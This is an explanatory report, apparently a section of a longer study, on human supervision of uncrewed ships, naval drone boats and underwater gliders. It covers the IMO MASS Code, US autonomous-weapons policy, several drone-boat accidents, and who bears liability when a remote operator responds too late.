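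A useful exercise would mix simulated attacks with false alarms and unusual but correct orders. Operators who isolated the ROC at every alarm would stop all the attacks but would also abandon ships that needed them. The company should record both how long operators take to isolate an intruder and how often they block a genuine order. It should run some exercises at night, with the normal number of staff and the ROC's own telephones switched off, to check whether the master can reach the backup without using the network under attack.

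## How are naval craft and underwater vehicles supervised when contact is rare?

An underwater vehicle can be out of contact for hours even when it is working normally. Its operators can't supervise it the way a remote operations centre (ROC) supervises a ship, so they make most of their decisions before it dives. Navies face a milder form of this problem with surface drone boats, because an enemy may jam the radio link.

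### Rules outside the MASS Code

The MASS Code does not cover warships or government ships on non-commercial service, and warships are also largely exempt from SOLAS. COLREG applies to all vessels on the high seas, including naval ones, and requires a proper lookout at all times. Beyond that, each government mostly writes its own rules for supervising the craft it owns.

An accident on Lake Erie showed the weakness of this arrangement. On the evening of 10 August 2024, a 45-foot recreational boat travelling at about 20 knots ran over a 16-foot research drone belonging to NOAA, the US government's ocean and weather agency. The Maritime Executive's *NTSB Calls for Better Regulation of USV Navigational Safety* reports that the drone's pilot was working from home. The drone was in a "hold mode" that kept it in position, and its navigation cameras were off. The collision destroyed the drone and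 threw the boat's operator to the deck, causing minor injuries.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, found that NOAA had not monitored the drone adequately or kept a proper lookout. The drone rose only one foot above the water in three-foot waves, so the boat's operator had little chance of seeing it. His radar was off, and so was his AIS display, which would have shown him the drone. Leaving both off is legal on a boat of that size.

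A pilot with a working camera might have prevented the collision. If he had spotted the boat half a nautical mile away, he would have had 90 seconds before impact. Taking control would have required 20 seconds, and in the remaining 70 he could have moved the drone about 70 metres at 2 knots. The distance and the drone's speed are assumptions, and waves might have hidden the boat from a camera so close to the water.

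Schuler (2026), in *NTSB Calls for New Rules for Uncrewed Vessels After Lake Erie Collision*, links the collision to gaps in US safety regulation. The NTSB wants the Coast Guard to set national standards for uncrewed vessels' visibility, collision avoidance and safe navigation.

### Human judgment over the use of force

The best-known US military rule on autonomy, the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), concerns weapons. It requires designers to build them so that the people in charge can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to any use of force. The Arms Control Association points out that the directive does not define "appropriate levels", so the phrase is about as open as "ample time" in the MASS Code.

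Pentagon policy doesn't require a person to approve every shot. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reports that a semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only targets that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further input. It still counts as autonomous if an operator can override it. Two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff normally have to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the military fields it. A substantial change to its algorithms, mission or operating environment requires a new review.

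A weapon that defends a deployed uncrewed vessel is exempt from this senior review if an operator supervises it and it fires only at objects, such as an incoming drone, and not at people. But if an enemy jams the operator's link to the vessel, the operator can no longer override the weapon.

The directive partly addresses this by limiting the weapon's task in advance. A weapon should complete an engagement within the period and area its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it should end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing. A boat with a jammed link can't get that input, so its weapon has to stop. Stopping is a workable fallback for a weapon, but the boat carrying it still has to avoid traffic, and the directive's safeguards address unintended attacks rather than collisions.

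The directive does not cover unarmed platforms. The US Navy's Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARC), a 16-foot drone boat, can be used for surveys as well as strikes. *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise* (Barrett, 2026) reports on the type's first exercise with live weapons. A GARC comes under the directive only when it is armed, but it needs the same lookout when leaving harbour whether or not it carries weapons.

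The directive's 2023 text may already be out of date. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the department 90 days to update it, a period that ended on 3 September. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), a law firm's briefing, suggests this could signal a major policy change. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a new targeting doctrine from April that envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

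### Should a warship rely on a human to step in?

In *Perils of the Human Operator in Maritime Autonomous Systems*, the British specialists Frizell and Weir (2024) advise warship designers to avoid human monitoring. They start from the scale used for automated cars. At Level 3, the automation is in control and a person watches it, which people do badly for long periods. At Level 4, nobody has to watch, but a person takes over when the automation reaches its limits.

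A car can plan this handover, for example before it leaves the motorway, and pull over if the driver isn't ready. On a warship, battle damage may force a handover without warning. The operator then has to take charge of a situation that is too complex for the software and that she hasn't been following, perhaps alongside her main duties. If the software normally works well, she will also be out of practice.

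Frizell and Weir conclude that designers should either keep the operator in control, with software helping her, or automate a whole task and assume that nobody will intervene even if it fails. They warn against adding recovery software as a second line of defence, because if that fails too, the operator steps in later and has more damage to deal with. The same could happen on a merchant ship that goes through two fallback states before anyone checks on it.

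Frizell and Weir base their argument on human-factors research and experience with cars, without trials on a warship. It applies well to emergencies and crowded waters, where operators get little warning. It is less convincing for a merchant ship on the open sea, where constrained autonomy can give the operator several minutes to prepare. They accept that a human can take over with enough training, time and information.

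They mention a six-level scale from SARUMS, a European Defence Agency group on the safety of crewless vessels. The scale gives the whole ship a single level, which they consider better suited to small craft than to a warship with many systems.

### Two drone-boat accidents in 2025

On 23 June 2025, a support boat was towing a US Navy drone out of Channel Islands Harbor in California when the drone's engine started. The drone accelerated past the boat and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water. Rescuers recovered him, and he declined medical attention. In DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*, a Navy spokesperson attributes the accident to an "inadvertent command" but does not say whether a person or a technical fault caused it.

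The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) states that a human sent the command, which is more than the Navy said. Dawn's *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025), a Reuters report, cites a person with direct knowledge who blames both software failures and human error for this accident and a second one in July. This explanation is plausible but rests on one anonymous source. None of these accounts mentions a failed stop command.

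A stop command would probably have come too late. If the drone was 15 metres behind the boat and accelerated by one metre per second every second, it would have drawn level in about five and a half seconds, well before an operator who needs 20 seconds to take control could stop it. Before the tow, the crew could have disconnected the engine's starter or fuel supply so that no command could start it.

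In the July accident, a drone boat stalled during a test off California. While officials tried to fix a software problem, another drone boat hit it at high speed and rode over its foredeck. The second boat, apparently a GARC, seemed to continue on its course. The video of the collision is too short to show whether anybody tried to stop it afterwards.

The people in charge knew that one boat had stalled, so they had a reason to stop the others or send them away. There is no public information on how long they had to act. At 25 knots, a boat 200 metres away would reach the stalled one in about 16 seconds, so somebody would have had to order the stop as soon as the first boat stalled, before investigating the fault. Stopping all nearby boats automatically when one fails would be faster still.

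Reuters also found that the Pentagon had paused a contract worth almost $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied control software for some of the boats. The company defended the safety of its product, and the pause does not prove that its software caused either accident. The Navy has since moved to larger craft. *US Navy wants more visible role for drone boats as one deploys* (Seck, 2026) reports the first deployment of a medium-sized drone boat in October 2026.

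### When someone simply takes the boat

An uncrewed boat has nobody aboard to resist a boarding party or cut a towline. On 29 August 2022, an Iranian Revolutionary Guard ship in the Persian Gulf towed away a Saildrone Explorer, an unarmed, wind-powered drone seven metres long that the US Navy was using to gather data. The Navy sent a patrol ship and a helicopter, and the Iranians released the drone after about four hours. On 1 September, an Iranian frigate took two more from the Red Sea. Two US destroyers responded, and the frigate returned the drones the next day. Iran described the drones as a hazard to shipping.

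The remote operators could raise the alarm within minutes but could do little else, since a slow sailing drone can't outrun a frigate. The outcome depended mainly on how far away the nearest friendly warship was. At 30 knots, a ship 60 nautical miles away needs two hours to arrive.

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea gives naval drones some protection from seizure. Other countries may not seize a warship on the high seas, but the Convention defines a warship as having a commissioned officer in command and a crew under military discipline, which is hard to apply to a boat without a crew. The Convention also gives similar immunity to ships that a state owns or operates solely for non-commercial government service. A government can therefore demand a drone's return without proving that it is a warship, though the country that seized it may dispute whether a small drone is a ship.

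### Why underwater vehicles have to wait longest

Seawater conducts electricity, so radio waves fade quickly in it. A satellite signal disappears within centimetres below the surface. Very low frequency signals can reach a submarine some metres down, but they need very large transmitters on land and carry little data.

Sound carries much further than radio underwater, but it travels at only about 1,500 metres per second. A message to a vehicle 10 kilometres away takes almost seven seconds, and the reply takes as long again. The low data rate is a greater problem than the delay. At 1,000 bits per second, a 100-kilobyte photograph takes more than 13 minutes to arrive, so an operator can order the vehicle to surface but can't steer it by its camera. Somebody also has to keep a ship or buoy within range, which is expensive on a mission lasting weeks.

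The Seaglider, a research vehicle about as long as a person is tall, usually works without such an escort. It moves without a propeller: a pump shifts oil in and out of a bladder to make the vehicle rise or sink, and its wings turn this movement into forward motion at about half a knot. At a vertical speed of 10 centimetres per second, it can dive to 1,000 metres and return in around five and a half hours. It contacts its operators by satellite only when it surfaces.

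The longest delay can be twice that. If a sensor fails just after the dive begins, the operator learns of it five and a half hours later, when the glider surfaces and sends its data. If the glider stays up for 15 minutes and she needs 20 to wake up and choose a response, it dives again before she can answer. Her order reaches it at the next surfacing, more than 11 hours after the fault. The glider could avoid the second wait by staying at the surface until she answers, but it would drift and might get in the way of ships.

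Urgent problems under water therefore almost never meet the usual condition for relying on an operator, which is that the response deadline must exceed the maximum response time. The vehicle has to deal with them alone. This is Frizell and Weir's second option, though operators of underwater vehicles adopt it because they have no choice.

### Limits set before the dive

Since nobody can intervene during the dive, the operators decide beforehand where the vehicle may go and when it has to give up:

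| Limit | What it should prevent | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Route and area boundary | Entering a shipping lane or another country's waters | The vehicle has no satellite position under water and may misjudge where it is |
| Maximum depth | Water pressure crushing the hull | The depth sensor is faulty |
| Minimum height above the seabed | Hitting the bottom | The echo sounder misses a steep slope or a net |
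| Surfacing timer | A long silence after a software fault | A ship or ice is overhead |
| Abort conditions, such as a leak or low battery | Loss of the vehicle | Too little power or buoyancy remains for the ascent |

Operators give a Seaglider a target depth, a greater depth at which it aborts the mission, and a maximum dive time. After aborting, it stays at the surface and reports its position. Many other underwater vehicles carry a weight that a separate timer can release, so they float up even if the main computer has frozen.

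The boundary is the least reliable of these limits. A current of half a knot is as fast as the glider and could carry it five kilometres off its route during one dive. Operators should therefore draw the boundary at least that far from anything the glider has to avoid.

Surfacing is the usual fallback because it restores contact, but it also puts the vehicle at risk of being hit by a ship. A glider at the surface is even harder to see than the drone on Lake Erie. Its operators can't check for traffic before it comes up, so their main precaution is to route it away from shipping lanes.

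### What merchant ships could adopt

Limits on time and area would transfer well to merchant ships. An operator could permit the imagined container ship to navigate by itself for 30 minutes within a marked area of open sea. If she did not renew the permission, the ship would alert a second operator and then enter its fallback state. This would reveal an operator who had fallen asleep or a control room that had stopped working. Conventional ships already have a similar alarm, which checks every few minutes that the officer on the bridge is awake. An operator supervising six ships, however, would have to renew a permission 12 times an hour, and might start doing so without looking at the traffic.

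Merchant ships should also copy the physical lockout that would have prevented the June accident. Before a tug crew attaches a line or a pilot climbs aboard, someone should disable any machinery that could injure them, and only someone at the scene should be able to re-enable it. This applies to vessels of any size, but a large ship may need its engine to hold position, in which case the lockout can cover only the mooring winches and other nearby equipment.

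Scheduled contact is useful only as an extra check. An operator can tell from a missed report that something is wrong, but a merchant ship's reports would have to be minutes apart, because the ship in the earlier open-sea example could wait eight minutes for a human. At 15 knots, it would travel more than 80 nautical miles in five and a half hours.

An underwater glider weighing about 50 kilograms can abandon its mission and float until someone collects it, but this fallback depends on the vehicle being small and far from traffic. A drifting container ship may block a strait or run aground and spill fuel. Small size alone isn't enough, since the drone on Lake Erie caused about $100,000 of damage to the boat that hit it.

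Frizell and Weir are willing to accept occasional failures if the automation does better than people overall. This position is also easier to defend for a glider than for a cargo ship, because a glider's owner usually bears the whole loss when it fails, while a failure in a cargo ship's software may harm the crew of a fishing boat who never agreed to the risk. A shipowner who wants to rely on automation without human help would need far stronger evidence that it is reliable than a glider operator does.

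## Who is responsible when the human responds late or not at all?

If a cargo ship runs down a fishing boat because the ship's operator took control too late, the fishing crew will want compensation, and prosecutors may look for someone to charge. The MASS Code makes one person, the master, responsible for the ship, but it does not determine who must pay or who is to blame. Neves da Luz, in *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*, distinguishes the master's operational responsibility from legal liability, which the Code leaves to other law.

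### One master at a time

In every mode of operation, one human master, aboard or in a ROC, is responsible at any given time (II/8.7.3). If anyone is on board, the master should be too (II/14.2.1.12). Several masters may take turns during a voyage, each with enough time to become aware of the situation before taking command.

On the imagined container ship, command would pass ashore when the crew leaves by boat at the start of the fairway. This is an awkward time for a handover, because the ship is about to enter waters where it can't wait long for a human to respond. The new master, in the ROC, should therefore start following the departure well before the crew leaves.

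The rule that a ship with people on board should also have its master there would apply even to an uncrewed ship that rescues survivors from a life raft. But under III/21.2.4, survivors should have a way to communicate with a ROC, which suggests that the drafters expected the master to stay ashore. A flag state will probably have to treat rescues as an exception.

The Code also leaves open which tasks the master may hand to a remote operator. IMO's *Report of the MSC-LEG-FAL Joint Working Group on Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (2024) records an agreement that masters can delegate certain tasks but not their overriding responsibility and authority. In May 2026 the Maritime Safety Committee saw no need for separate provisions on delegation, according to the IMO. The company therefore has to specify in writing which tasks each of them has. Otherwise, after a collision, the master and the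 operator could each claim that watching the fishing boats was the other's job.

### Can one person be master of several ships?

The Code allows each ship only one master at a time, but it does not prohibit a master from being responsible for several ships. In 2023, governments agreed that one master may have this responsibility "under certain conditions", as IMO's *Joint MSC-LEG-FAL Working Group on Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS-JWG) 2nd session* (2023) reports. They left the conditions to IMO's committees. The adopted Code's chapter on crewing contains neither the permission nor the conditions.

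The drafters clearly expected ROCs to operate several ships. However, IACS's *Comments of substance on document MSC 111/5/6* (2026) pointed out that the draft ROC certificate allowed for a connection to only one ship, although a single workstation might serve several.

A flag state could therefore accept one master for several ships, provided all are empty. Emergencies are the main difficulty, because the master should be among the people who can take control of the ship in trouble (II/13.4.3). A master of six ships who is dealing with an engine fire on one remains responsible for the other five but cannot attend to them. A relief master could take command of the five but would lose time getting to know each ship, so the company would do better to have the relief follow all six from the start of the watch.

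### Duties outside the Code

Article 94 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires every state to exercise effective jurisdiction and control over ships flying its flag, and to ensure that each is in the charge of a qualified master. Neves da Luz argues that the Convention does not require the master to be on board, so a master ashore can satisfy it if the flag state's control is effective.

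Investigating a late or missing response is harder when the remote operations centre (ROC) is outside the flag state. One delegation to the 2024 working group noted that a ROC, unlike a ship, is not an extension of the flag state's territory. The IMO's Legal Committee had already concluded that the flag state and the host state would need to make arrangements. Without them, the flag state's investigators might have no right to enter the ROC.

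Rule 5 of the collision regulations (COLREG) also requires every vessel to keep a proper look-out at all times, by sight and hearing and by all other suitable means. The rule dates from 1972, and it is unsettled whether cameras and microphones count as sight and hearing if nobody is watching or listening. Under constrained autonomy, the operator may look away for several minutes, leaving software as the only look-out. A flag state that approves this arrangement accepts the software as sufficient, but a court in another country might disagree.

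Under Rule 2, nothing in the rules excuses a vessel or its owner, master or crew from the consequences of neglecting the rules, or of neglecting a precaution that good seamanship or special circumstances require. An owner therefore can't defend a collision just by showing that the software followed the steering rules. Rule 2 doesn't mention ROC companies or software makers, but other law can still make them liable.

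The International Safety Management (ISM) Code, which is binding under SOLAS, requires the company that operates the ship to assess the risks, give the master the support needed to do the job safely, and appoint someone ashore with direct access to top management. Under the MASS Code, the company's safety management system should also cover the ROC, document who does what and preserve the master's overriding authority. A separate company may run the ROC under its own safety system and certificates if the flag state agrees (II/11.3). Either way, companies are responsible for providing enough operators and early enough warnings, since a master can't hire staff or redesign an alert.

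### Punishment, permission and compensation

Criminal law punishes people or companies, usually for serious carelessness or worse, and the prosecution must meet a high standard of proof. After a collision on the high seas, Article 97 of the Convention allows only the flag state or the accused person's own country to prosecute the master or anyone else in the ship's service. If that includes a remote operator, the country where she works could prosecute her for such a collision only if it was also the flag state or her own country. In coastal waters, the coastal state can often prosecute too.

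A flag state can take regulatory action, such as suspending an operator's qualification or withdrawing a ROC's certificate, without proving a crime. In a civil claim for compensation, the claimant usually has to show only that the defendant was more likely than not at fault. Employers normally pay for their employees' negligence, so the operator will rarely pay damages herself.

Criminal, administrative and civil proceedings over the same collision can end differently. A prosecutor may drop the case against an operator, the maritime authority may require her to do more training, and her employer may have to pay for the damage.

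### A collision 30 seconds too late

Suppose that the container ship is sailing through heavy rain at sea while its operator watches two other ships as well. The company told the flag state that the ship would warn her at least three minutes before the last safe moment to act, and that she might need up to two minutes to respond. All the figures are invented:

| Time from the alert | Event |
|---|---|
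| 90 seconds before | The radar registers a small echo, and the software starts checking whether it is a boat |
| 0 seconds | The software alerts the operator |
| 60 seconds | The last moment at which a turn would avoid the boat |
| 90 seconds | The operator understands the situation and orders a turn |
| 150 seconds | The ship hits the boat and injures a fisherman |

The operator responded 30 seconds before the company's limit, but this was still 30 seconds too late to prevent the collision. She had received two minutes' less warning than the company had promised. If the software had alerted her at the first echo, she would have had 150 seconds and could have turned with a minute to spare. Even that warning would have been shorter than the promised three minutes, so the rain had probably reduced the radar's range below what the approval assumed. The ship should also have acted on its own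 when the 60 seconds ran out, but it kept its course.

The fisherman has five possible defendants:

| Defendant | Main allegation | Best answer | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote operator | She took 90 seconds when she had only 60 | Her employer allowed two minutes | Time of her first action, other open alerts, her test results |
| Master | He let her watch three ships in heavy rain | The weather and workload were within approved limits | Weather data, watch plan, earlier reports of late alerts |
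| Shipowner | The ship kept a poor look-out and gave too short a warning | The boat had no lights | Radar and camera recordings, previous alert times |
| ROC company | It had too few operators on duty | Its staffing matched the approved plan | Rosters, number of ships at each desk |
| Software maker | The software spent 90 seconds on one echo and did not start a fallback | The owner changed the settings or sailed outside the design limits | Software version, settings, record of its decisions |

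The claim against the operator is weak. A court would compare her with a competent operator, and it would be hard to argue that she should have responded within 60 seconds if nobody in the company's tests had done so. The claim would be much stronger if she had acknowledged the alert after five seconds and then finished a telephone call before intervening.

The master's responsibility under the Code does not by itself make him liable for damages. The fisherman would have to identify something the master did wrong, such as ignoring reports that alerts were arriving late. If the master had passed those reports to the company and the company had done nothing, the reports would be evidence against the company instead.

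The fisherman's best claim is against the shipowner, because the ship's system gave its operator half the time she might need. In countries that apply the 1910 Collision Convention, each vessel's owner pays in proportion to that vessel's fault. If the fishing boat was worth €400,000 and a court found it one quarter to blame for showing no lights, the shipowner would owe €300,000 for the boat, plus compensation for the injury.

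The claim against the ROC company depends on whether it kept to the approved plan. If it had assigned her a third ship without approval, it could be liable to the fisherman and might have to reimburse the owner under their contract. In its briefing *IMO adopts international safety code for autonomous shipping* (2026), the law firm Hill Dickinson sees clear scope for claims against ROC operators and suggests that shipping contracts may start to allocate these risks.

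The software maker is more responsible here than the operator, because its product used up 90 seconds and failed to act at the deadline. Under II/10.5, software should be auditable and traceable to the companies that develop, deploy or operate it. This helps to identify the maker, but the claimant still needs a legal basis for suing the company. In the European Union, a new product liability directive treats software as a product and applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. It would help the fisherman claim for his injury but not for his boat, because it excludes property used only for work.

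#### If nobody was at fault

Suppose instead that everyone had designed, tested and used the software carefully, but it misjudged an echo nobody could have expected. Under the 1910 Convention, each side bears its own loss if a collision is accidental or its cause remains in doubt, so the fisherman might receive nothing for his boat.

Strict liability would close this gap by making the owner pay without proof of fault. According to the IMO, one state in the May 2026 debate stressed the importance of liability, including possible strict liability for ships with higher levels of autonomy. Owners could reasonably object that they would pay for accidents for which a conventional ship's owner would owe nothing, even if autonomous ships proved safer overall. But the owner chose to use the software and can insure against its mistakes, while the fisherman had no say. A strict rule that reduced the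 payment when his boat shared the blame would be fairer than leaving him with the loss.

Owners also have some protection already. Most large shipping countries let them limit their total liability according to the ship's size. Under the current version of the main convention, a ship of 10,000 gross tonnage has a limit for property claims of

1.51 million + (8,000 × 604) = about 6.3 million

in special drawing rights, an International Monetary Fund unit worth somewhat more than a US dollar. An owner loses this protection by causing the loss intentionally, or recklessly and knowing that it would probably result. Months of ignored reports about late alerts could support such an argument. The convention covers operators, managers and people for whom the owner is responsible, but probably not an independent software maker. After a large accident, claimants might therefore sue the maker to get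 around the limit.

#### If the operator never responds

An operator who slept through a three-minute warning would be at fault, although her employer would normally still pay for the damage. The company might share the fault if it had no second alert to a colleague. If she was dealing with a fire on another ship, the company's staffing would be the more likely cause. If the link had failed and she never received the alert, investigators should examine the connection and the fallback before her conduct.

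The master also has duties after the collision. Article 98 of the Convention requires states to make masters help people in danger at sea, including those on a ship they have just hit. Neves da Luz points out that a remote master can only do this if the ship has the means. If the container ship sailed on because it had no way to recover a man from the water, that would be a separate failure, mainly the company's.

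### What the logs can prove

Under II/9.10, a ship's systems should log enough detail to fully reconstruct its operation, including remote operation and automated decisions. The flag state and accident investigators can request the data. Hill Dickinson expects such records to replace interviews with masters and crews as the main evidence.

An earlier draft also contained a separate standard for the navigation system's records. Spain and the United Arab Emirates proposed removing it in *Comments for consideration in the finalization of the MASS Code* (2026) because they considered that other provisions, including the one on data logging, already covered it. The adopted navigation chapter omits the standard, but II/9.10.6 applies the existing SOLAS rules on voyage data recorders (ships' black boxes) to every MASS.

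In the example, the logs should show when the echo appeared, when the alert sounded and when the operator acted, but only if the clocks on the ship and ashore agree. If the ROC's clock was 35 seconds fast, an order logged 90 seconds after the alert was in fact sent 55 seconds after it. The operator would have acted in time, and investigators would have to ask why her order had no effect. The company should synchronise the clocks and log any difference between them.

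The minimum storage period of 30 days may be too short. Under the 1910 Convention, a claimant has two years to sue, so a company that deletes its data after a month might destroy the evidence before it receives a claim. The voyage data recorder may keep some of it, but the rosters and earlier alerts are in other systems. Companies should preserve everything as soon as they learn of an accident.

The Code provides for authorities to access the logs but gives no such right to the operator or the fisherman. The companies that hold the logs may have an interest in blaming someone else. A flag state could require these companies to give a complete copy to any operator under investigation, and courts can often order disclosure in civil cases.

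Even a complete log cannot show what the operator understood. It can show that the system displayed the boat on her screen, but not whether she recognised it. A screen recording would help, since it might show that another window covered the boat.

### Does naming a master make accountability clear?

The case for a named master is partly practical. A coastguard officer dealing with a drifting ship needs one person who can make decisions rather than a chain of contractors. The master's overriding authority also lets a professional refuse to sail when alerts are arriving late, even if managers object. Without a master, the owner, the ROC company and the software maker could each blame the others, and a victim could run out of money before establishing who was liable.

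The opposing argument is that someone can be blamed because of their title without having any real control. In the collision, the master was responsible throughout, but he could have done nothing useful in 60 seconds unless he was already watching. Neves da Luz calls this a "capability gap", in which someone has responsibility without the information, time, authority or means to exercise it. He thinks this describes the risk more precisely than a "responsibility gap", in which nobody is responsible.

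Friedman (2026), in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, sees a contradiction in calling a ship autonomous while requiring human oversight. This is less of a problem under constrained autonomy, which relies on both autonomy and human oversight. She also asks whether a spill caused by a ship without human intervention would count as pollution under the Convention, which treats pollution as a human act. It probably would, because the definition includes substances that people introduce indirectly, and people decide to send the ship to sea.

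Seafarers have good reason to worry about being blamed. The International Transport Workers' Federation's *Report of IMO meeting September 2019* (2019) lists the definition of a seafarer, the meaning of "master" and the status of remote operators among the gaps the IMO had identified. The Code has since defined the remote operator and set out the master's role, but it does not define a seafarer.

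That definition could affect who receives protection. IMO's *Legal Committee, 112th session (LEG 112), 24* (2025) reports the adoption of guidelines on the fair treatment of seafarers detained over alleged crimes. In his closing speech a year later, *Legal Committe (LEG 113)*, IMO Secretary-General Dominguez (2026) still listed unfair criminalisation among the problems to eliminate. An operator in an office might not qualify as a seafarer under the guidelines, although prosecutors could charge her over the same collision. Governments should explicitly extend the guidelines to such operators.

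Shipping Australia (2026), which represents the industry, wants people who deal with these ships to know who has authority during a port approach and how the parties should address liability. Naming a master clarifies who has authority but does little to clarify liability, because an insurer also needs to know what the owner, the ROC company and the maker have agreed to pay.

It makes sense to keep the master but separate command from blame. After an accident, investigators could first compare how much warning the ship gave with the response time the flag state had approved. If the warning was shorter, as in the collision, they should presume that the people who designed and approved the arrangement were at fault, not the person at the desk. Evidence of real carelessness, such as the telephone call, could overturn that presumption.

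A company might react by declaring a very long response time to protect its staff. The ship would then have to warn them that far in advance, which would require better sensors or lower speeds, and the flag state should refuse approval if the ship could not do so. The presumption would also give masters a stronger reason to report late alerts, since the reports would help protect them.

### Liability and insurance after an attack

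If an intruder steers the ship onto a reef, the intruder is the obvious wrongdoer but often unknown, abroad or unable to pay. The master remains responsible for the ship's safe operation under the Code, but it would be unfair to treat the intruder's orders as the master's own. A court should ask whether the master and the company took reasonable precautions and responded sensibly, for example by isolating the ROC. An operator whose session the intruder used might share the blame if she had given away her password, but not if the intruder came in through a server she did not control.

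The owner's liability depends on the kind of damage. Collision claims generally require fault, and leaving a default password in place might count. For spills of a ship's own fuel, the Bunkers Convention makes the owner strictly liable unless the owner proves that a third party "wholly caused" the damage on purpose. This defence should fail if poor security contributed to the spill, and a company that had ignored the IMO's recommended controls would struggle to use it.

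The owner's insurance may not cover losses from unauthorised control of the ship. Hull insurance pays for damage to the ship itself, and liability insurance, usually from a mutual association of shipowners, pays other people's claims. Many hull policies include a clause called CL380, which excludes losses from the use of a computer or other electronic system "as a means for inflicting harm". A newer clause, LMA5403, keeps this exclusion but confirms that the policy's normal cover continues for other computer-related losses. The owner might therefore be insured for a grounding caused by an accidental software fault but not for one caused by an intruder.

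The cause will often be uncertain. After a grounding like the MSC Antonia's, the owner could argue that the receiver had failed, and the insurer could argue that someone had sent false signals. Under English law, the insurer normally has to prove that an exclusion applies, so weak evidence would favour the owner. If a government was behind the attack, a separate exclusion for war risks might apply. An owner can buy extra cover for cyberattacks and war, and should check that the two policies leave no gap.

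An owner with poor security could also lose insurance cover. Hill Dickinson notes that insurers may demand proof of satisfactory cyber defences before they offer a policy. English law also lets a hull insurer refuse a claim if the owner knowingly sent an unseaworthy ship to sea and this caused the loss. An owner who sent a ship out knowing that intruders still had access to its steering system would risk such a refusal. The ROC needs its own insurance, because one intrusion there could damage several ships with different owners and insurers.

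### The Legal Committee in 2026

Rules on liability would have to come largely from the IMO's Legal Committee, which met in April 2026 for its 113th session (LEG 113). The *LEG 113 meeting summary* (2026) by LISCR, the company that runs Liberia's ship registry, reports that the committee adopted a revised road map for its work on autonomous ships. The committee declined to set up a working group on them for its next session because it considered this premature until the Maritime Safety Committee had made more progress on the Code.

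That reason no longer applied five weeks later, when the Maritime Safety Committee adopted the Code. The Legal Committee could now start work on liability without waiting for the mandatory version. According to gCaptain, the IMO's earlier review of its treaties left liability for autonomous decisions unresolved, along with the master's legal role and the duties of remote operators. The Code partly addresses the last two, but not liability.

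During the April session, one participant insisted that autonomous ships must not weaken the link between a ship and its flag state. The committee also discussed a conventional ship that had sunk, leaving claimants unable to enforce its insurance, and expressed concern that some registries lacked the capacity to assess insurers. LISCR does not connect this case with autonomous ships, but a flag state that certifies an uncrewed ship should likewise check that its insurer can pay and that the policy covers a cyberattack, because the injured fisherman may have nobody else to claim from.
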